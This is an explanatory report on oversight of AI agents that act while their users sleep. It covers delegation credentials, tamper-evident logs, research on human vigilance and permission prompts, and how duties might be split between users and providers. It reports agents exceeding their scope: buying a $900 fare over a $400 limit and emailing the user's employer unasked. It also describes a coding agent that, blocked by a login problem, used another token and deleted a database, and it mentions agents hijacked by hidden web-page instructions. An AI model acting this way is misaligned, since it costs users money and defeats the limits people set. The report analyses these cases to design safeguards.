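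A price limit is easier to put in a token than an instruction like "find me a sensible flight". South and colleagues therefore distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, such as a card, a folder or an email account. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language. They suggest that an AI model could translate the user's plain instructions into formal rules for the user to review, though they accept that users may miss errors in the translation.

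Resource limits would also have prevented the email to the employer. If the user had granted access to their card and calendar but not their email account, the agent could not have sent any email from that account, even though the user never thought to forbid it. But a user who wants a capable assistant will be tempted to grant access to everything.

The credential protects the user only if the airline enforces it, and South and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on third parties. If the airline receives the limit, they expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for arguments about apparent authority. This would shift some risk from the user to the airline, which might therefore prefer not to receive the limit. In return, the airline would get strong evidence against a user who bought a $380 ticket and later denied authorising it.

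### What standards bodies have done since

Payment companies have moved fastest. Besides Google's signed mandates, *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents and a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. General standards for identifying agents are less advanced.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way, and how to bind those actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, NIST was still planning the project that would demonstrate answers.

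That project will start with agents inside companies, where one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Agents that individuals run might follow in a later round, so the sleeping traveller may be among the last to benefit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, explained that consumers are harder to help because a business has little control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell it from the customer if they share a login. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is in the early phases of developing credentials that bind agents to their users. NIST warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

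An October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, called for agents to act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. The foundation's response to NIST (2026) described a gap between what people expect identity systems to do for agents and what organisations have put in place. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying their own agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

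The IETF's OAuth working group spent the autumn discussing how the standard should change for software that acts with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that a proposal under discussion there is not yet a standard. In November the group met with another that works on software identities. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that the two groups discussed how loosely engineers have distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. Chan and colleagues had drawn that distinction for AI systems two years earlier.

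Work on logs is further behind. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) describes records that would let an auditor reconstruct the chain from a user's intention to the final action, including each delegation. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which accepts such drafts from anyone and does not endorse them. Its uses include payments and long-running autonomous agents, so it would suit the overnight booking.

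*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May for a session to explore whether to start formal work on tracing agents' actions. The IETF declined the request in July but held such a session in San Francisco in November. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and gave the most time to an open discussion of what a working group should cover. An agreed format for agents' audit records is therefore probably years away.

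### What makes a log useful as evidence

A log in the provider's own format can still be good evidence, but it has to show how the purchase came about, including any steps that failed. If the agent's request for approval at 2 a.m. timed out, that matters as much as the purchase. Numbering the entries makes a deletion easier to notice, but it doesn't reveal actions the software never recorded. Comparing the provider's log with the airline's can expose some of those omissions.

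Accurate times matter because disputes often depend on the order of events. Suppose the user revokes permission at 02:11:00 by the provider's clock, and the airline sells the ticket at 02:10:50 by its own clock. If the airline's clock is 30 seconds slow, the sale actually came after the revocation. Companies can avoid such errors by synchronising their clocks to a common source and recording the time zone.

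Tamper-evidence means that others can detect a later change. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's code. If someone changes the limit from $400 to $4,000 the next morning, that entry's code changes, and so does every code after it. A provider that controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so it should regularly send the latest code to an independent party. If the provider then rewrites an earlier entry, its codes will no longer match the one it sent. The codes don't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

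Finally, someone has to keep the log until the dispute arises. A 72-hour log would help a traveller who finds the $900 charge in the morning, but not one who finds it on a monthly statement. Contract lawsuits can begin years after the event. *Visibility into AI Agents* adds that logs may need to outlast the agent, since harm can appear after it has stopped running. The user also needs access to the log, which a company may not hand over willingly, as the Autopilot case against Tesla showed.

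### Recording duties for AI systems and cars

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and let companies monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

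These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An ordinary travel agent isn't high-risk, so the Act would not require a log of the $900 purchase even after those dates. Article 12 is also designed for safety monitoring and doesn't specify how to prove who authorised an action. The Act does require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but *IDs for AI Systems* points out that they may still not know which system it is.

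Rules for automated cars address authorisation more directly, because a court may need to know whether a human or the system was driving at a particular second. UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires a car to record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to about a second. The car must protect the data against manipulation and have enough storage for about six months of use.

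Germany's Road Traffic Act similarly requires cars that share the driving with a human to store their position and the time whenever control changes hands. The owner must delete the data after six months, or after three years if there was a crash. For Level 4 vehicles, the keeper must also record when manoeuvres were approved and store details of the data connection, which could show whether the technical supervisor had a usable picture. California requires driverless cars to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision and keep it for three years.

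An agent's log could copy the simplest of these ideas by marking each step as approved by the user or taken by the agent alone. In Great Britain, a user-in-charge may have to prove that the car was driving itself, and an agent's user could need similar proof that the agent acted alone. But a log entry that the user tapped "approve" doesn't show whether they read the request, just as a car's record doesn't show whether the person behind the wheel was looking at the road.

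### A log of the flight booking

An investigator who combined the provider's, airline's and bank's records might find the following entries for the $900 ticket. The entries are invented, for a case in which the agent had an identifier and all the clocks showed the same time.

| Time | Whose record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00:14 | Provider | User signs grant 7F3: one ticket home, at most $400, expires 08:00 |
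| 22:00:41 | Provider | Agent instance 52 starts work under grant 7F3 |
| 02:10:31 | Provider | Fare search finds one flight: $900, non-refundable |
| 02:10:44 | Provider | Agent's stated reason for booking: "last seat that arrives in time" |
| 02:10:48 | Provider | Spending check returns "no limit found" |
| 02:11:05 | Airline | Booking request arrives from instance 52 with no grant attached |
| 02:11:09 | Bank | Bank approves $900 card payment |
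| 02:11:12 | Airline | Airline issues ticket in the user's name |
| 02:13:02 | Provider | Instance 52 emails the user's employer about the new flight |
| 07:14:50 | Provider | User opens the app |

The log is good evidence that the user set a $400 limit and that the provider's system stored it. It also shows that the airline never received the limit. That helps the airline keep the sale and strengthens the user's claim against the provider for the extra $500. Staying up would probably have made no difference, because the user would have had only 17 seconds to step in between the failed check and the booking request.

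"No limit found" suggests that the provider's software lost the limit somewhere between the grant and the spending check, but the log doesn't show why. The provider's code may have read the wrong field, or the model may have failed to pass the limit to the check when it was supposed to. The provider and the developer could argue over this for months, and an expert would need the code and test results to settle it. The agent's stated reason, like the "confession" in the PocketOS case, is weaker evidence than the commands, though it was at least given before the purchase.

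The log is less useful for the email. It shows that the agent sent the email, but not whether the user would have wanted the employer to know or had ever given the agent access to their email. The last entry also doesn't prove that the user was asleep until 7:14, since a notification might have appeared on their phone at 2:11.

### Copied agents and chains of sub-agents

Software is easy to copy, so one identifier can end up on several agents. *IDs for AI Systems* has rules for the copies a provider can detect. A session that the user saves and reopens keeps its ID, because its history is still relevant. If the user makes the agent redo a step and continues with both versions, each version gets a new ID linked to the original. A model that someone has trained further, or fine-tuned, gets a new system ID linked to the old one. But a user can avoid these links by pasting an old conversation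 into a new session. A provider could look for sessions with similar contents, though Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses.

Spending limits can fail when an agent is copied. If two copies of the flight agent hold the same $400 grant, each could buy a $380 ticket without exceeding the limit. *Provable Authority* describes a system that checks a central record before each transaction, reserves the amount against both a per-purchase limit and an overall limit, and then issues a credential that works once. The second copy would get no credential because the first had already used the allowance. This works only if both copies have to go through the same record and the airline refuses agents without such a credential.

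Sub-agents raise a similar difficulty when different companies provide them. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a case in which a user directs an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents with several providers. If the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and then to its user. The paper notes that the police could also trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, so IDs may only save time. The user could also choose providers that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone company requires them.

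Each sub-agent should also have no more authority than the agent that created it. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for data. The accounting agent replies with a formal statement of how it interprets the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the first agent or the user approves it. When the user is asleep, only the first agent can approve it, so one agent checks another's interpretation of what the user wanted.

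The older token standard, RFC 8693, doesn't fully solve this. It lets a token list every agent in a chain, but services are supposed to base access decisions only on the person and the current agent, with earlier agents listed for information. The list would help an investigator trace a sub-agent's origin, but it wouldn't stop that sub-agent from buying the wrong ticket. NIST's August post mentions newer specifications that would narrow the permission each time an agent passes it on.

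### Stolen credentials

Many credentials are tokens that work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people often leave these tokens unprotected in ordinary files, and that they may stay valid for a long time and give access to far more than the task requires. The PocketOS deletion followed this pattern, although no one stole the token.

One defence against token theft is to bind the token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's machine. The agent must prove with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Short expiry times limit how long a thief can use a token that lacks this protection. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting tokens.

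None of this helps if an attacker hijacks the agent through hidden instructions on a web page. The request then comes from the real agent with its own key, and the log looks normal except for the page the agent read just before. Narrow permissions are better protection, since a hijacked agent that can spend only $400 on one flight can't empty an account.

Identifiers could also harm an innocent user whose ID is stolen. If courts and companies assume that IDs are reliable, that user will struggle to show that another person's agent sent the spam. *IDs for AI Systems* therefore warns against treating IDs as the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation. An investigator should also look for supporting evidence, such as when the user signed the grant and whether the agent's earlier activity fits the instructions.

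### Privacy and unread logs

A record that traces every action to a person can also be used to watch that person. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline might learn from its website only that someone searched for flights, but the agent's instructions reveal the medical condition, the budget and the interview. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine what they know about its user, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites.

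The sign-in service in South and colleagues' design can collect even broader information, because it can identify every business that asks it to confirm the agent's token. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym for each business, which stops those businesses from comparing records. They also discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a transaction needs. The airline has to know that someone authorised the purchase and that the payment will go through. Flanagan points out that checking an agent's authority doesn't necessarily require knowing who gave it.

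Someone still has to hold the link between the pseudonym and the person, or the hotel owner could never find out who was behind the false review. The provider or the issuer of the identifier could hold it and disclose it only under a court order. *Visibility into AI Agents* similarly suggests that investigators should have to show a compelling need before seeing records that identify a user. This is a sensible compromise, but a hacker could steal the link, and a government could demand it for worse reasons. Collecting less data is safer, so there is a case for keeping detailed logs only of payments and public posts, and much sparser logs of searches and reading.

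Detailed logs also accumulate faster than anyone can read them, and an absent user may never open theirs. An unread log can still be used to settle a dispute months later, but preventing harm requires checking entries as they arrive. Chan and colleagues propose that software flag breaches of clear rules and pause the action until the user explicitly approves it, as banks do when they suspect fraud.

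## How much oversight can an inattentive person provide?

An inattentive person can set limits before an agent starts work, answer a few clear questions while it runs, and check a summary afterwards. They can't watch it closely for eight hours or take over sensibly within a few seconds. Psychologists learned most of this by studying people in factories and cockpits before AI agents existed, and recent experiments on people who approve agents' actions have had similar results.

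Many safeguards for agents end with a person pressing "approve". Chan and colleagues, for example, suggest a pause for suspicious actions, which protects users only if they read and understand the approval request.

### Why people are poor at watching machines

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can in industrial plants and leave the rest to human operators, which is mostly watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. Both tasks become harder once a machine does the ordinary work.

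People's attention fades as they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran in the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed more of them as the session went on. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but somebody must then notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

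People also check a machine less when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Someone who cooks dinner while an agent books a flight has such a competing task. Checking less is partly sensible, since a hundred checks of a reliable agent may find nothing, but a person who has stopped checking will miss a bad booking when one occurs.

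A person who has to take over also needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly step in has no such preparation and acts on very little information. A user whose phone wakes them with "Approve $900 fare?" has the same difficulty, because they don't know which flights the agent has ruled out or whether the seat will still be available at 7 a.m.

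Bainbridge saw a more basic problem in asking people to check a computer that engineers installed because it made better decisions than people. Operators who can't follow the calculation can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, which she called "an impossible task". That is too pessimistic for much of what an agent does, because comparing a result with your own wishes is much easier than checking how the agent reached it. A user can't repeat a search through thousands of fares, but they can see that $900 is more than $400.

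She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a system that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. When a login problem blocked the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, the agent found another access token and carried on. If it had stopped and reported the problem, nobody would have needed to be watching to prevent the deletion.

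### How long drivers take to resume control

A Level 3 car may ask its driver to take over at short notice, so designers need to know how long someone who has been reading or watching a film will take to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

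The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety margin, because some drivers take far longer than most. Demanding tasks such as reading also tend to slow drivers down. More warning helps up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long its particular driver will need and add a buffer.

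Experiments may make drivers seem more capable than they are. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, people in a simulator had four or eight seconds to take over at 90 km/h and change lanes near roadworks. Each trial lasted three to five minutes, far less than Mackworth's half hour, and participants could guess that a request was coming, though not exactly when. Real cars may also give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two vehicles and measured warnings that came only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, which is shorter than the fastest study average in the review.

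A sleeping driver is the closest match to a user who sleeps while an agent works. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied 24 volunteers who had slept little the night before. They napped in a simulator during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. The simulated car then raised their seat, sounded a warning and gave them up to 30 seconds to take over. After waking from the deeper stages of sleep, they weren't significantly slower to take control than when they had stayed awake, but they made more errors in the manual driving that followed. Their hearts beat faster, but their brain activity still showed signs of sleep.

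So a fast response is weak evidence of a good one. A user who taps "approve" 20 seconds after their phone wakes them may be no more alert than these drivers. The study was small, and approving a fare is easier than driving, but its results support giving people time to wake up. Tomzig and colleagues cite aviation guidelines that recommend pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking, and the incident that followed injured seven passengers. A user could often take 20 minutes if the agent waited, though a driver usually can't.

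### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections may only reflect a preference for another approach, but people evidently do push back when they have a whole plan to consider.

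Anthropic tested the prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's "auto mode", in which a separate program reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

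The program also caught nearly everything the testers caught. They stopped only six commands that it had let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89% to about 90%, but it would have required asking a person about every command.

Anthropic sells this product, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. But many real users have stopped reading. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval.

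In the study of agent autonomy described at the start, people used full automatic approval and interrupted the agent roughly twice as often once they had gained experience. Not every interruption catches a mistake. Anthropic found that people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. People also supervise difficult work less closely. They were involved in some way in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks sent through the company's general service, but only 67% in complex ones.

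*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their approval is not always a sign of trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A provider that treats past approvals as permission for future actions may be giving the agent freedom that users never wanted it to have.

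*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Complacency occurs when people have competing tasks like these.

Reading every prompt carefully may still not be enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" seems routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose an agent copies salaries into a report at midnight and at 3 a.m. asks to share the report with a supplier. The request seems harmless to a user who doesn't know that the report contains salaries.

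### An experiment with everyday tasks

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

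In one group, participants allowed or denied every action themselves. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| How the group made decisions | Average prompts | Average time | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
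| Allowed or denied every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Decided what the AI model referred to them | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects written rules to replace supervision, and it would be worse overnight, when nobody would be there to answer.

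Showing people fewer prompts didn't help either. The AI model referred all seven overreach actions to the people in its group, but they still approved 46% of them. The group that decided everything itself did no worse, perhaps because eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Their rules sent 31 people the request to call the airport and confirm the flight, and all 31 approved it. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the assistant read private messages. However, no real messages or money were at stake, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

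### Three hundred actions in one night

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in an eight-hour night. Six of them, or 2%, are mistakes with serious consequences, spread evenly through the night, and the rest are harmless.

If the user must approve everything, a prompt arrives every 96 seconds. At five seconds each, the answers take 25 minutes in total, but the interruptions leave the user no sleep. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, this user has a 17% chance of stopping the first mistake and a 5% chance of stopping each of the other five. On average, the user stops 0.42 of the six mistakes.

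Now suppose the agent asks only about the six, in plain language, and the user spends 30 seconds on each, or three minutes in total. A user who stops 60% of them, about the rate in Yan's first group, misses 2.4 on average.

This design depends on software recognising which actions matter. If H is the number of harmful actions, f is the share that the software asks about, and c is the share that the person stops when asked, then:

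missed = H × (1 − f × c)

| Design | Prompts | User's time | Mistakes missed, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is asked about every action | 300 | 25 minutes | 5.6 |
| The user sees only the six that matter | 6 | 3 minutes | 2.4 |
| The software recognises only 89% of the six | About 5, plus any false alarms | Just under 3 minutes, plus any false alarms | 2.8 |
| The user sees all six but stops only 17% | 6 | 3 minutes | 5.0 |

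A short list doesn't guarantee careful answers, as the last row shows. Even then, the user misses slightly fewer mistakes and spends about an eighth of the time.

Asking about everything maximises f but can reduce c so much that the result is worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In its example, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person does worse than one that refers five. The study used no human subjects, so it shows how fatigue could have this effect but not how many questions are too many for a real person.

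A sleeping user cannot answer any of these questions, so the agent has to hold the six actions until morning. A firm spending limit avoids some of the delay. If the limit is $400, software can reject a $900 fare and keep looking without asking anyone.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring a human overseer can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies for algorithms that help governments make decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, but Green concludes from the research that people generally can't. The policies therefore give officials and the public false confidence, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. They also let agencies and vendors avoid accountability, because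 a person supposedly made the final decision.

The second step is more original. Green argues that a useless human check not only wastes the person's time but also removes pressure to fix or reject the algorithm. A travel company with unreliable spending controls could similarly advertise that customers approve every purchase. Customers would feel safer, and the company would have less reason to repair the controls. If a customer tapped "approve" on their two-hundredth prompt and lost $900, the company could blame the customer, who would become a moral crumple zone.

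Defenders of human oversight can answer that the evidence counts only against bad designs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how large platforms have moved beyond simple approval or rejection. Microsoft, for example, argued in a response to US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. The difference between the rejection rates for plans and for single commands gives this reply some support. But Yan's rules also seemed like an improvement, and people who used them let more overreach through, so a company needs evidence that its own design works.

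People can also cope with events that no designer expected. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, criticises her field for treating variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work if people could not adapt. This is a good reason to keep someone available for unusual cases, but a weaker reason to rely on that person's approval of three hundred ordinary ones, where they have little to contribute and may lose concentration over time.

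Green's argument also fits some agents better than others. He wrote about officials who decide other people's cases. A user who supervises their own travel agent knows what they wanted and loses their own money if it goes wrong, so they have more reason to pay attention than an official with a long queue. That incentive helps with the $900 ticket but not in the false review case, where the hotel owner's reputation depends on how carefully a stranger reads a prompt.

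Human review can be valuable even if it doesn't catch more errors. Someone who has lost a benefit, for example, may reasonably want a person to hear their side. But that is an appeal, when the reviewer has time and a specific complaint to consider, and it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the error as it happens.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works, then win public approval. Companies that sell agents could meet the evidence requirement by planting dangerous requests among ordinary ones and publishing how many their customers stop. Anthropic's experiment was such a test, although one run by an independent body would be more credible. Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default, but it still recommends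 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the 13.6% result, that advice makes sense only if the person reviews a few important changes, and not in the middle of a long series of prompts.

### Tasks that suit an absent user, and tasks that don't

Setting limits suits an absent user because they do it while awake and without time pressure, but the limits have to be definite. In Yan's study, the few "never" rules automatically blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, while "ask" only postponed the decision. A provider could request a maximum price, and tell anyone who chooses "ask" for an overnight task that the agent will wait until morning. Limits can't cover everything, since a user who thinks to cap the fare may not think to forbid an email to their employer.

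An inattentive person can answer an occasional alert if it is clear and leaves them enough time. The alert should describe the effect of the action, such as "spend $900, no refund", instead of showing a technical command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that alerts also make clear whether the user could recover from the action. If nobody answers, the agent should do whatever is easiest to undo, which usually means waiting.

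A user can realistically review an agent's work afterwards if the work is still a draft. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a user called Kai describes running a coding agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and getting three pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A proposed change normally takes effect only once someone accepts it, so Kai could sleep while the agent worked and still decide whether to accept the changes. A user has much less control when the agent reports a non-refundable purchase it has already made.

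*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three oversight practices: monitoring an agent in real time, steering it, and auditing its work afterwards. An absent user can only audit. They may also skim, and the agent's own summary may omit a mistake. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions research that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust. A list of payments, messages and deletions taken directly from the activity log would be harder to distort than a summary written by the agent.

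People can't realistically watch an agent continuously for more than short periods. OpenAI's Operator agent has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. That may be reasonable while the agent sends one message, but not for a night of work, because Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention applies even if the user stays awake.

It is also unrealistic to expect a user to take over instantly. In the invented log of the flight booking, the user had 17 seconds between the failed spending check and the booking request. PocketOS had nine seconds to stop the deletion. Drivers in experiments often react faster than that, but they are already in the car and usually expect a warning. An agent's user might have to wake up, find their phone and work out what had gone wrong. Software therefore has to stop any action that must be stopped within seconds.

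## Which duties should rest with the user, and which with the companies behind the agent?

It seems fair to make users responsible for setting clear limits before an agent starts work and for acting on a problem once they know about it. A user who is asleep while the agent works can do almost nothing, so the companies behind the agent should be responsible for those hours, when their software can still check a fare or hold back an email.

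Current law only partly follows this division. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems but exempts people who use them privately. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for agents that shop for consumers, but the proposal is not yet law.

### What a user can do before, during and after

A duty is unfair if an ordinary person cannot perform it, and of little use if a court cannot tell afterwards whether the person performed it.

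| When | Possible duty | Could an ordinary person do it? | What a court could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose a suitable agent | Partly, since they can read what it is for but can't test it | The product description and the warnings on the sign-up screen |
| Before | Set the task's scope and a spending limit | Yes, if the app asks | The saved settings or a signed grant |
| During | Be reachable | Only at times they have chosen | The hours the user entered |
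| During | Respond to alerts | Yes, if they are awake and the alert is clear | When the alert arrived, when the user opened it and how long the agent waited |
| After | Review what the agent did | Yes, if the list is short | Whether the app showed such a list, and when the user opened it |
| After | Report mistakes | Yes | The date and time of the complaint |
| After | Revoke the agent's access | Yes, if one control stops everything | The time of the revocation, and anything the agent did later |

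Users can't run a thousand test bookings before picking a travel app, so their duty to choose well has to be modest. They should not give an agent a job that its provider has specifically warned against, or one that it has already done badly for them. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" shouldn't count as such a warning, because users can't learn from it whether the agent ignores fare limits.

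A spending limit is much easier, but the design of the app matters. If the app asks "What is the most I may spend?" and the user enters "no limit", they have accepted the risk of an expensive ticket. But if the limit is an optional field three menus down, a user who leaves it blank is hardly careless. Design also matters for the email to the employer. A user who connects their inbox so that the agent can find a booking reference has not obviously agreed to let it send emails, and the app could ask about that separately.

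Users shouldn't have a general duty to be reachable, because that would rule out the overnight use that companies advertise. Users who say when they will be available could have a narrower duty. Suppose a user promises to answer until midnight, then ignores three clear alerts about a $380 fare, which rises to $450. It is fair for them to pay the extra $70. They should not have to pay for a $900 ticket that the agent bought because nobody answered, since silence is not consent. Records can show that an alert reached a phone, but not that anyone saw it. If the agent waits when nobody answers, courts will rarely have to decide whether the user saw the alert.

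Waiting is harder when a task is half finished, for example if the agent has cancelled the old flight but not yet bought the new one. The provider should prevent this by having the agent secure the new seat first, or not start the exchange when the user is unavailable.

The user's duties can be stricter after the agent has acted. A user could reasonably be given two weeks to review a list of its payments, messages and deletions. EU consumers already have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, though not flights, without giving a reason. Once the user knows about a mistake, they should promptly report it and stop the agent.

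A user who breaks one of these duties should bear only the loss that the breach caused. If they find a mistaken $200 purchase on Monday but leave the agent running, and it makes another for $300 on Wednesday, they should bear the $300 but not the $200, because their delay did not cause the first loss.

### What the companies have to supply

Most of these user duties depend on something that a company controls. A user can't revoke the access of a sub-agent they have never heard of, or review purchases that the app doesn't list. So each user duty implies at least one for a company:

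- The provider should ask for a maximum price before the agent receives a card, and ordinary software should enforce it.
- The provider should make the agent hold irreversible actions when nobody answers.
- It should build the morning list from the activity log, and supply one control that stops the agent and all its sub-agents.
- The developer should measure how often its model breaks explicit limits, and give providers the results.
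- A seller that receives a limit with an order should refuse a sale above it.

Someone must also be able to act at night on complaints like the hotel owner's about the false review. A large provider can staff a night desk, while a small one could automatically pause public posts until morning after a credible complaint. That would invite false complaints, but delaying a review by a few hours does little harm.

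A company that fails to provide one of these controls shouldn't be able to blame the user for not using it. This is a judgement about fairness, and most existing law does not include this rule.

### Where EU consumer law expects a human

EU consumer law is a good test of how much work such a change involves, because it is detailed and mostly assumes a human shopper. Busch (2026) examined that assumption in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. He cites some estimates suggesting that agents could handle 10% to 20% of online shopping transactions by 2030.

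Consent is the clearest difficulty. EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly, before they order online, that the order obliges them to pay, which is why European checkout buttons carry labels such as "order with obligation to pay". If the seller doesn't obtain that acknowledgement properly, the contract doesn't bind the consumer. The rule also covers flights, but Busch finds it unresolved whether an agent can give the acknowledgement for its user. If it can't, the sleeping traveller might not have to pay for the $900 ticket. The airline would then face the same uncertainty over every ticket an agent buys, including the $380 ones that travellers want, and would have a good reason to turn agents away.

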